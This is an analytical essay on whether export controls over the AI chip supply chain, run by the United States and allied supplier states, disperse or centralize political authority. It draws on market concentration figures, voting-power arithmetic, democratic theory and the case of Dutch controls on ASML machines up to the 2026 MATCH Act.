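# Does Control of AI Chip Supply by a Few Allied States Centralize Political Power?

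## Who makes AI chips, and the two claims about who governs through them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 for about $34,000. Data centres link thousands of these chips to supply compute, the processing capacity that AI developers own or rent. A few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan provide the software, machines, materials and memory for making the most advanced chips. Since October 2022 the US government has broadly restricted the sale of AI chips to China, and several allied governments restrict the sale of the machines that make them.

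Those restrictions have started an argument about political power. Some argue that governing AI through the chip supply chain leaves authority dispersed, because no state owns the whole chain. Others point to the chain's chokepoints, the steps that buyers cannot replace in the near term. They reply that the supplier states, whose firms control these steps, end up writing rules for outside states, which control none of them and never agreed to the rules. In one version of this reply, Washington writes the rules alone.

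### One chip, from design software to data centre

Nvidia designs its H100 chip in California with specialised software. MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, names two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, as key suppliers of that software. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Google, Amazon and AMD also send their own designs there. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, nearly the entire world supply of AI chips passes through TSMC, most of whose plants are in Taiwan.

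TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Japan's part is less visible, but Shin-Etsu and Sumco are leading suppliers of the wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes much of the equipment that coats and etches them.

The printed circuit, or logic die, does the arithmetic, but it needs very fast memory beside it. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then sets the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with wiring dense enough to carry data between them at the required speed. The finished chip goes into a server in a data centre, most probably in the United States. The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

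The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then a shortage of memory that analysts expect to last through 2027. Leading-edge logic was easier to get, because phone and computer makers also buy it and the AI firms could outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity and memory supply by value in 2025. All other buyers, public or private, had to compete for the remainder even before any export rules applied.

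### How concentrated each step is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A firm with 90% of the market contributes 90 × 90 = 8,100 points, while a single rival with the other 10% would add only 100. A pure monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

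The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole chain with figures as of July 2026.

| Step | Main firms and their home states | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany) | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% (all of Taiwan) | none given |
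| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |

Most of these numbers can be reproduced from market shares. The packaging figure is the 90% calculation above. In memory, shares of 57%, 22% and 21% give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, exactly the published value. Shares of 31%, 30% and 13% would produce the 2,030 for design software.

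Two entries, both from Akimitsu, deserve less trust than the others. He presents Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge logic as a 2025 figure but credits it to a 2021 study, and TSMC has since been investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. He also gives one unnamed firm, evidently Nvidia, 86% of AI chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia at roughly half of the units sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at over 60% of capacity. The 86% figure may leave out chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Even with both corrections, the steps in making a chip are far more concentrated than the cloud services that rent it out.

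All of these index values are calculated by firm, which can mislead when the question is about states. In memory, if SK Hynix is the leader, the two South Korean firms together hold 78% or 79% of the market, and the index is about 6,600 by country instead of 4,174 by firm. The gap is wider among developers of AI models. Akimitsu finds an index near 500 when he counts organisations and above 5,000 when he counts countries, because American and Chinese developers release most of the models. His 2026 figure covers only part of the year.

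Counted by country, several steps are close to national monopolies, but different countries hold them: the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and packaging, South Korea for most memory, and the United States for most design software. The first of the two claims rests on this pattern. China also has a near-monopoly, in primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. It produces about 99% of the world's supply, which gives that market an index of 9,804.

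### Where the compute is

Several states take part in making AI chips, but most of the finished chips end up in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. In July, a United Nations scientific panel gave a higher combined figure for the top two countries, roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). The panel's figure covers a narrower category than all AI compute, so the two estimates need not conflict.

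Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and virtually no access to training-grade compute in more than 150, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Even among the OECD's member countries, most of which are rich, a 2023 pilot count described in the organisation's *The geography of AI compute* found public cloud services capable of training advanced models in only 13. Four more had services fit only for running models. The count left out private and government machines, so it understates what some of those countries have. It also recorded only whether a site had suitable chips, not how many.

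A map of data centres is an imperfect guide to who controls the computing power in them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that users can rent a distant machine over the internet. A foreign owner may also control a machine on home soil. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign entities run the facilities. The Oxford researchers set a stricter test, under which a country needs data centres on its territory and domestically owned cloud firms to operate them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that only the United States,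 China and a handful of European countries pass it.

An outside state can therefore buy chips, host a foreign company's data centre or rent capacity from abroad. In each case someone else sets the terms, some of which are commercial and some of which come from export law.

### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the list of controlled items and handles licence applications.

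A seller first checks whether its product is on the list. For AI chips, this depends largely on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. The seller then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the sale needs a licence based on these factors together, the seller applies, BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the government approves the sale, refuses it or approves it with conditions.

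The procedure is older than AI. During the 1980s the Reagan administration debated for years whether to let India buy an American supercomputer. According to *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on the justice of technology controls, the Pentagon objected because of India's nuclear weapons programme and its ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray.

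Conditions on export licenses can matter as much as refusals. For example, US licensing policy requires sellers of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to show that exporting the chip to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Much of that capacity consists of Taiwanese fabrication and packaging and South Korean memory. In effect, the US government has put a condition on how firms use the output of other countries' factories.

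So far the goods are American. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a South Korean company builds a deposition machine, which lays thin films of material onto wafers, and a chip factory in China orders it. The rule works through these steps:

1. The company checks whether its machine is of a type that BIS lists. Deposition machines for advanced chips are.
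2. It checks for a link to US technology. American technology or software used directly in producing the machine is enough. So is a chip inside the machine that came from a plant using American tools, and nearly every chip plant uses some.
3. It checks the destination and the buyer. China is on the list of destinations.
4. If the answer is yes each time, the company needs a licence from BIS, even though the machine never enters the United States. If it ships without one, it risks fines, and BIS can bar it from buying American parts and software.

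BIS introduced this version of the rule for chipmaking machines in December 2024. It exempted shipments from a list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption can support either side of the argument. Washington exempted governments that ran comparable controls of their own, which suggests that it valued their cooperation, but Washington also decided which countries were on the list.

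The commercial effect can be large. Epoch AI estimates that South Korea's Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to the product.

### The dispersal claim

Nobody appears to have published the dispersal claim as a complete argument, but its parts exist separately, and a strong version combining them would run as follows. Making an advanced AI chip requires every step in the supply chain, and firms under at least five governments hold steps that others cannot soon replace. No government alone can therefore promise chips to anyone, and several could halt production by withholding what their firms make, so a lasting policy needs agreement among them. These governments also answer to courts, legislatures and voters at home, which limits how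 they can use this position. The realistic alternatives, such as leaving control with a few AI developers or giving it to a single world regulator, would put authority in fewer hands.

Epoch AI supplies the technical premise that production depends on interdependent steps and grows only as fast as the slowest of them. Akimitsu gives some support to the legal premise, observing that antitrust authorities cannot reach the most concentrated layers because these are foreign or state-controlled, but he does not conclude from this that power stays dispersed. He expects governments to fight over those layers with export controls and industrial policy, and he warns that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply in effect controls whatever requires it.

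An article from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, comes closest to stating the premise about democracies explicitly. Written before the European Union passed its AI Act, it describes compute as concentrated "in a set of companies and democratic countries that follow the rule of law". It draws on an interview with Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who proposed that cloud providers screen their customers and the computations those customers run. Neither the article nor the passages it quotes from Matheny say that authority would remain divided among the supplier states. Domestic accountability is also limited, because Kenyan voters cannot punish the Dutch or American government for a bad export rule as its own voters can.

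### The counterclaim

The opposing view is easier to attribute. The Cairo Review argues that "silicon borders are coercive" because powerful actors decide unilaterally who gets access to AI infrastructure. The essay gives three reasons for calling this unjust. It follows the philosopher Aaron James in holding that trade should give every participant fair gains, and the political theorist Charles Beitz in holding that states in an interdependent economy should share essential resources fairly. It also draws on Laura Valentini's view that coercive structures may be impossible to justify to everyone subject to them.

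Only the third objection is directly about authority. A supplier state could answer the first two by selling more chips on better terms. Valentini's objection would remain, because the buyer would still live under rules it had no part in making, and the seller could change them again. The essay accepts national security as a legitimate reason for some controls, but it disputes the habit of weighing justice against security as though both were ordinary interests. It also warns that governments can use powers they acquired for security as tools of economic coercion.

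In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) draws on political economist Susan Strange's concept of structural power, the capacity to set the framework within which others must act. He also uses Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "chokepoint effect", by which whoever controls a hub in a global network can cut others off from it. US policy on chip exports changed considerably between the Biden and Trump administrations, but Ereli reads both as treating access to chips as "a sovereign American prerogative to grant or withhold". A country that aligns itself with Washington gets chips, but has to stay aligned to keep getting them.

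The UN panel also warns that a country that depends on foreign models and cloud services may get the use of AI but lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). In an article carried by the NZ Herald, Lehdonvirta compares compute producers to oil producers, who have had an outsized influence on international affairs, and says they "could have something similar".

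The strongest form of the counterclaim is that sharing a supply chain does not give states shared authority over it. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington regulate foreign factories it does not own. Where allied governments do have a real say, they agree on terms among themselves, and most other states are subject to terms they had no part in setting.

Ereli's account has a gap here. He calls TSMC and ASML indispensable, yet he places only the United States and China in the top tier of his hierarchy. The Netherlands appears only as part of the European Union, one tier down, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have no stated place. If those governments can successfully refuse US demands, the version of the counterclaim in which the United States rules alone is wrong. The broader version could still be right, because Kenya or Brazil would have no more say under a dozen governments with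 vetoes than under one.

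## How to tell whether authority is dispersed: vetoes, conditions and consent

People use the word "authority" when they ask whether the Netherlands can refuse a request from Washington, and also when they ask whether Kenya has any say over chip rules. These are different questions, so two observers can look at the same supply chain and reach opposite conclusions. Separating them requires simple arithmetic about who can block a sale, and then a standard for judging when people have consented to a rule.

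### The power to deny and the power to permit

A government has the power to deny if it can stop a buyer from getting chips or tools, and the power to permit if it can ensure that the buyer gets them. When a buyer needs every input, any supplier state can deny access, but none can permit it alone. For example, the Dutch government can stop a new factory from making the most advanced chips by withholding EUV machines, but it cannot supply the factory's other inputs.

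Suppose a buyer needs an input from each of five supplier states, and each state refuses 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To raise that chance to 90%, each supplier would have to refuse only about 2% of the time.

The 59% figure rests on the strong assumption that the five governments refuse buyers independently. Access would be 90% if they always refused the same buyers, and 50% if no two of them ever refused the same buyer. Allies that consult each other probably agree on many refusals, which would put access above 59%.

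This arithmetic is a problem for the dispersal claim. Constitutions often give several bodies a veto to restrain government. A second legislative chamber makes it harder to pass a law, and citizens stay free of the law while the chambers disagree. In the chip supply chain, every veto holder must agree before a sale can happen, so extra vetoes restrain the buyer. In the example, the buyer would have better odds if one government with a 10% refusal rate decided for all five.

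### How a refusal becomes a condition

A supplier that can refuse to sell chips can also attach conditions to a sale. Suppose the chips would be worth 100 units to a country, and its next best option, such as renting foreign cloud services, would be worth 30. The country gains from any deal whose conditions reduce the chips' value to it by less than 70, so a supplier state could demand inspections or a change in foreign policy and still reach a deal. This requires a credible threat to refuse. Refusing would lose the supplier's own firms a sale, but a government worried about security may consider that a small loss.

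Now suppose five supplier states each set conditions that cost the country 20. The country would accept any one set, but together they cost 100, so it gives up on the chips, although none of the five governments meant to exclude it.

Even when the total is bearable, the buyer must meet every supplier's conditions at once. If one government caps a purchase at 50,000 chips and another caps it at 20,000, the buyer can get only 20,000, and the government with the higher cap cannot raise that limit. Conditions can also conflict. For example, one supplier might require a data centre to disclose its customers while another forbids it.

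Ereli describes this kind of bargaining in the Gulf, where the deals that followed President Trump's visit in May 2025 combined chip allocations with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Supplier governments can also gain information, because whoever controls a hub can observe what passes through it. Ereli calls this the "panopticon effect", a term borrowed from Farrell and Newman. For example, a government can learn from a licence application who is buying chips and what for, even if it approves the sale.

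### When the buyer can go elsewhere

The position reverses when several states make interchangeable goods. No state can deny the buyer the goods alone, because any of the others can permit the sale. If five such suppliers each refuse 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Even if each refused 90% of the time, the buyer would find a seller in 41% of cases.

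A ban on substitutable goods works only if every supplier joins and stays in. Each has a commercial reason to hold out, since the last remaining seller gets all the business. A government that wants such a ban has to persuade or bind the other suppliers.

Few real inputs fit either description exactly. If South Korea refused to sell a buyer high-bandwidth memory, the buyer could in principle turn to Micron, but during a shortage Micron would lack the spare capacity to replace its larger Korean rivals quickly. A buyer with ten years to prepare may find or build alternatives that it does not have this year.

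### Counting votes on a ban

The Banzhaf index measures how much influence each member of a group has over a collective decision. It is named after John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose devised it first, in 1946. The calculation starts with a list of every winning coalition, meaning every set of members that can secure the decision it wants. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would no longer win without that member. A member's index is the number of coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

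In a hypothetical case, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make interchangeable chipmaking machines and are considering a ban on sales to one buyer. The table compares a world without extraterritorial rules to one where a US rule binds firms in all three countries.

| States that support the ban | No extraterritorial rule | US rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fails | Works; United States critical |
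| Netherlands | Fails | Fails |
| Japan | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Netherlands | Fails | Works; United States critical |
| United States and Japan | Fails | Works; United States critical |
| Netherlands and Japan | Fails | Fails |
| All three | Works; all three critical | Works; United States critical |
| **Banzhaf index** | **One third each** | **United States 1; others 0** |

Without the rule, the ban needs the support of every coalition member, so each one is critical. The rule makes American support sufficient, so Dutch or Japanese support makes no difference to the outcome. If Washington exempted the Netherlands but not Japan, the ban would need American and Dutch support, and the index would be one half for each of those two states and zero for Japan. An exemption like the one Washington granted in December 2024 can therefore give an ally real influence, but the index is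 calculated as if the exemption were permanent, although Washington can withdraw it.

These figures are illustrations. They assume that:

- each government simply supports or opposes the ban, and every combination of positions is equally likely;
- the machines are perfect substitutes, and any one country could supply the buyer in full;
- firms obey the law, and Washington can enforce its rule abroad;
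- allies do not bargain or retaliate.

The assumption about substitutes matters most. If the buyer needed a different machine from each country, any of the three could impose the ban alone. Each would be critical only when it acted alone, so each country's index would again be one third. An extraterritorial US ban would not change this. It would take away the Dutch and Japanese governments' power to permit a sale, but they could still refuse to let their firms sell. The Dutch government would therefore keep its veto over new EUV machines even under a very broad US rule.

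The index also has a serious limitation for this subject. It gives each supplier one third whether a ban needs all three governments or only one, a difference that would matter a great deal to a buyer. An equal split among suppliers also doesn't help anyone else. If Kenya joined the vote as a fourth state, it would score zero in every version, because it makes no machines and its position could never change the result.

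### Who should have a say?

Kenya's zero is a grievance only if Kenya should have had some influence. The simplest standard is state consent, under which a rule has authority over the states that agreed to it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) rejects consent as a sufficient test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. It also argues that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto.

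Buchanan and Keohane find that counting only democracies' consent is insufficient too, although it is more plausible. A weak democracy's participation is "hardly voluntary" if staying out would seriously harm it. A small country that accepts a supplier's terms because it has no other source of chips is in much the same position. Its signature shows that it preferred the deal to no deal, which is weak evidence that it accepts the supplier's right to set the terms. Counting only democracies' consent also leaves out people in other countries who are affected by the results.

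*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle's appeal to the idea that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. An export ban affects a Kenyan hospital that wants to run its own AI system. A sale could affect people whom the buyer might harm with the chips, many of whom also live outside the supplier states. The principle therefore gives outsiders a claim to be heard, whether they would support a sale or oppose it.

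It is hard to settle whom the all-affected principle includes, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who belongs to the group. The political theorist Robert Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most matters could mean nearly everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then cannot be used to draw the boundaries of a decision-making group. The paper also questions why people with unequal interests in a decision should have equal rights over it. The principle explains why Kenyans might object to an American chip licensing rule, but not how BIS should count their votes against those of everyone else.

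The narrower all-subjected principle holds that everyone subject to a rule should have a say in making it. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) points out that the principle's many formulations often amount to different principles. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) develops a version about coercion. It follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that an autonomous life requires suitable mental capacities, an adequate range of options and independence from another person's will. On this view, coercion always invades independence, even if the person still has plenty of good options.

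Abizadeh counts both direct force and threats of future penalties as coercion. He argues that a liberal justification of coercion can be hypothetical, with reasons that take everyone's interests into account, while a democratic one requires that the people coerced actually have an opportunity to take part in the decision. Since a border regime coerces foreigners as well as citizens, he concludes that democrats must give foreigners a say in it. An official who considered foreigners' interests carefully would satisfy only the liberal standard.

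Export controls coerce some foreigners more clearly than others. A South Korean machine maker that ships to China without a required US licence faces penalties, which is a coercive threat in Abizadeh's sense. A foreign data centre that accepts American limits on resale faces a similar threat if it breaks them. A buyer whose order the seller declines has a weaker case for claiming coercion. The philosopher David Miller distinguishes coercion from prevention, which removes one option and leaves a person free to choose among the rest, and argues that prevention does not require democratic justification. On that view, a refused buyer may have a complaint about fairness but no right to vote on the rule.

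Theorists also disagree about how long the coercion must last. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state needs democratic legitimation only from people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. On this view, a firm that could switch to other tools within a year would have a weaker claim to a say than one with no realistic alternative.

In Philip Pettit's republican theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does so or threatens to. Washington would therefore dominate a country whose chip licences it could revoke at any time for any reason, even if that country had received every chip it ordered for ten years. A second supplier with an unrestricted veto would make the domination worse. Published criteria, a right of appeal or an alternative source of chips would reduce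 it.

Some critics object that Pettit looks for domination by an identifiable agent and so misses structural causes. The objection could matter for chips, as in the earlier example, where five suppliers' conditions together drove the buyer away even though no single government had demanded too much.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a more practical standard, which asks for more than legality and less than global democracy. They see no global public or political structure that could support democracy on that scale. Democracies that respect rights should normally give their ongoing consent to an institution. It should also meet three further conditions:

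- It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that a feasible alternative would not greatly exceed.
- Its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals.

The more fully an institution meets these conditions, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Outsiders often cannot check whether it meets them, so Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to publish usable information and give public reasons for controversial policies. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who gets to hold the institution to account. Otherwise, accountability could preserve an institution's faults, as it could at the World Bank, which was highly accountable to its largest donors. The supplier governments' accountability to their own voters has the same limit.

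Buchanan and Keohane wrote about multilateral bodies whose major actions require states' consent. Applying their criteria to a purely American export rule goes beyond that subject, but it is reasonable. They argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states when institutions constrain them. If so, a supplier club with written procedures could be an improvement for Kenya even if Kenya had no vote in it.

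Their third condition can also be used to check security policy. The Cairo Review recommends auditing whether export controls achieve their security aims or serve protectionism. The US supply condition on H200 sales to China is a good candidate for such an audit because it protects American commercial buyers whether or not it improves security.

### Is refusing to sell a form of rule?

One could accept all the standards of consent above and still deny that they apply here, because a state that declines to sell chips is not obviously governing anyone. Kenya has no prior right to ASML's machines and would not have them if ASML had never existed. It remains free to build its own, look for another seller or do without. On this view, a supplier's conditions are terms of an offer that the buyer can decline.

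This argument is persuasive for an isolated refusal, but less so for a permanent system of conditions. Buchanan and Keohane describe ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. A government that reserves chips for countries that adopt its security policies nearly fits that description. But many ordinary contracts also reward compliance, and few people would call a software company a government because of its licence terms. The difference depends partly on whether the party setting the conditions claims public authority and partly on how much the other party would lose by refusing.

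Refusing a supplier's demands might be too harmful, for instance, when the buyer needs what the supplier controls. The owner of the only well in a desert can direct the neighbours' lives by threatening to withhold water. The Cairo Review argues that AI infrastructure is becoming as important to economic participation as energy, water or trade routes. But it acknowledges that smaller models are useful for many everyday tasks and face more competition. It adds that access to AI infrastructure is valuable mainly where a country has the institutions to use it well.

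Raz's account of autonomy suggests a similar limit, because it holds that people need an adequate range of options but have no claim to any particular one. A country that can rent compute abroad has lost much less than someone without water. For now, necessity better supports a claim to some reliable compute than a claim to the newest chips. The claim to the newest chips would become stronger if hospitals or tax offices came to depend on systems that only those chips could run.

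Another reply is that the supplier has a monopoly. A shop's refusal to sell matters little when another shop is next door, but a buyer at a chokepoint has no alternative. Even so, a firm may have earned its monopoly through decades of investment, and that monopoly does not automatically make the firm's home state a ruler over its customers. The reply is more convincing when suppliers of substitutes agree to refuse together, because they have deliberately removed the buyer's alternatives. This is why competition law often treats an agreed boycott more severely than one firm's refusal. The analogy is imperfect for states, since many people regard a joint arms embargo as legitimate. The agreement's purpose and the process behind it also matter.

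The objection is weakest when applied to extraterritorial rules. When American law stops a South Korean company from selling its own machine to a foreign buyer, the United States is prohibiting a sale between two other parties, and its freedom to withhold American goods cannot justify that.

Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, argues that laws of this kind violate the right to self-determination when they subject a people to norms it has not freely endorsed. He recognises that international lawyers usually accept that a state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if there is a genuine connection, for instance because the conduct has substantial effects at home or targets the state's security. But he argues that even when a state has jurisdiction, self-determination further limits how it may use it.

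Criddle allows some exceptions. A state may regulate its own citizens abroad if they keep their political rights, and it may apply norms that the foreign people have already accepted, as in a treaty. By that reasoning, an American rule could be acceptable if it enforced a control South Korea had agreed to, but not if the United States imposed it because South Korea had declined to adopt it. Criddle's main examples are laws on political expression, counterterrorism, antitrust and data, so this application to chips is an inference from his general argument.

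Foreign firms' continued use of American tools is a poor sign that they consent to the foreign direct product rule. A defender of the rule could argue that it applies to products made with American technology, and that foreign firms chose that technology and could choose differently in future. But firms installed many of their American tools before BIS introduced the December 2024 version of the rule, and replacing them would be slow and expensive.

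Another defence appeals to the purpose of the control. *Extraterritorial State Action in the Global Interest* leans towards "benevolent unilateralism" because the alternative may be no action at all. The paper admits that states may serve themselves, but it would judge their actions by the values they advance. By that standard, a chip ban that prevented a mass-casualty attack would be a strong case. Criddle is sceptical. He argues that states typically extend their laws abroad after failing to win international support for their preferred policies, and often at other countries' expense. He also thinks they have other effective ways to deal with threats from abroad.

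Unilateral action may be justified if a threat is grave and no agreed measure would arrive in time. It would still be an exercise of power over people who had no say, so a good justification for a control is not evidence that authority over it is dispersed.

### Five questions for every case

The dispersal claim needs more than a list of countries with important factories. Their governments must be able to make different decisions from Washington's and have those decisions take effect. The counterclaim needs more than a refused sale, since it has to show that suppliers govern conduct beyond their own firms and territory. Five questions separate these possibilities:

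1. Who can deny? The answer depends on available substitutes and spare capacity. A refusal that a government has maintained against an ally's wishes is better evidence than a veto it has never used.
2. Who can permit? A government has this power only if its approval is enough for the buyer to get the goods. If Washington can block a sale that the Dutch government has approved, the Dutch government does not have it.
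3. Does the rule bind conduct abroad? A ban on domestic firms' exports is different from a ban on a foreign firm's sales, or from conditions on how a foreign data centre uses its chips.
4. Who had a say? Supplier states and outside states need separate answers. The ability to block or amend a rule counts for more than an invitation to comment on it.
5. Can those bound leave? This depends on the cost of leaving and the time it would take. If a country would lose access to advanced chips for years, its decision to stay says little about whether it consents.

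## The Netherlands and ASML: can a supplier state decide for itself?

The Netherlands has a stronger position than any other country that supplies chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines and also makes most of the world's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints with longer-wavelength light. If any supplier state can set its own chip policy, the Netherlands should be able to.

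Since 2019 the Dutch government has tightened its controls on these machines several times, each time in the direction Washington wanted. The Dutch may have had no real choice, or they may have shared American worries about China's military. The few cases where the two governments wanted different things are better evidence of whether the Dutch can decide for themselves.

### Dutch controls from 2019 to 2024

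In 2019 ASML was preparing to deliver its first EUV machine to China. The Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute under heavy US pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which summarises reporting by the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

The US government could not forbid the sale, because its rules covered a foreign machine only if its American content exceeded a set threshold, and this machine fell below it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X, recounts that Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. The newsletter's author has a reason to stress how well this persuasion worked, because he wants Congress to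 leave such efforts to the president.

If Rutte's government had kept the licence in force, American export law would not have stopped the delivery. In 2019 the Netherlands could therefore block this machine or, as far as US law was concerned, allow it. The Dutch government has barred EUV sales to China ever since.

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of AI chips and of American tools for making advanced chips. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip factories there without a licence. The rules limited sales by American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell Chinese factories many machines that their own governments did not restrict.

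ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how the United States usually adopted stricter controls first and then gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in late January 2023, but their governments did not publish its terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the Dutch asked for or refused.

In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the Netherlands would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines for national security reasons. The letter did not name China or ASML. From 1 September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer detail by placing a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

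The Dutch rule left out some older immersion models, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS began requiring an American licence to ship these two models to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands then added them to its own control list in September 2024, and ASML told its shareholders that the Dutch government would take over the licensing from the US government.

The transfer let Dutch officials decide each application, but they gained that power by adopting a control the United States had already imposed. How much independence this gave the Netherlands depends on whether the Dutch government then approved sales that BIS would have refused.

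When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's exports therefore stayed under Dutch licensing without any new decision by the Dutch government. But BIS could withdraw the exemption, which gave the government a new reason to keep its controls close to American ones.

Dutch and Japanese rules still let toolmakers service machines in Chinese factories, including models they could no longer sell there, while American companies could not service machines at factories known to make advanced chips. ChinaTalk calls this difference a major gap in the controls, and some members of Congress decided to close it by law.

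### What the MATCH Act would require

On 2 April 2026 members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. Senators introduced a companion bill the same month. Under the House text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The Commerce and State Departments list the machines to control and the factories that should not receive them. A machine qualifies if no "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, makes a comparable one in high volume.
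2. American diplomats ask every "allied supplier country" to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones.
3. By a fixed deadline, the departments either certify to Congress that all these countries have complied or name those that have not.
4. For the countries they name, the departments must extend US controls to the listed machines, to exports to the listed factories and to servicing there.
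5. If a country complies later, the departments may lift the US controls. If it then weakens its own rules, they must reimpose them within 60 days.

A country becomes an "allied supplier" by making the relevant equipment and not being a country of concern, without having to sign anything. The definition of equipment includes components, so Germany could qualify along with the Netherlands and Japan. Two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

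The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, regardless of performance, and some tools for etching wafers and depositing materials on them. Servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, staff training and remote troubleshooting. The bill exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and run.

The bill claims very broad jurisdiction. It covers any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little, whereas the EUV machine fell outside American jurisdiction in 2019 because it contained too little. Like the December 2024 rule, the bill also covers a machine if a chip inside it depends on American technology.

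The US government could also restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. Such restrictions could affect ASML because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's machines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee changed the bill considerably before approving it 36 to 8 in April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) contains the revised text.

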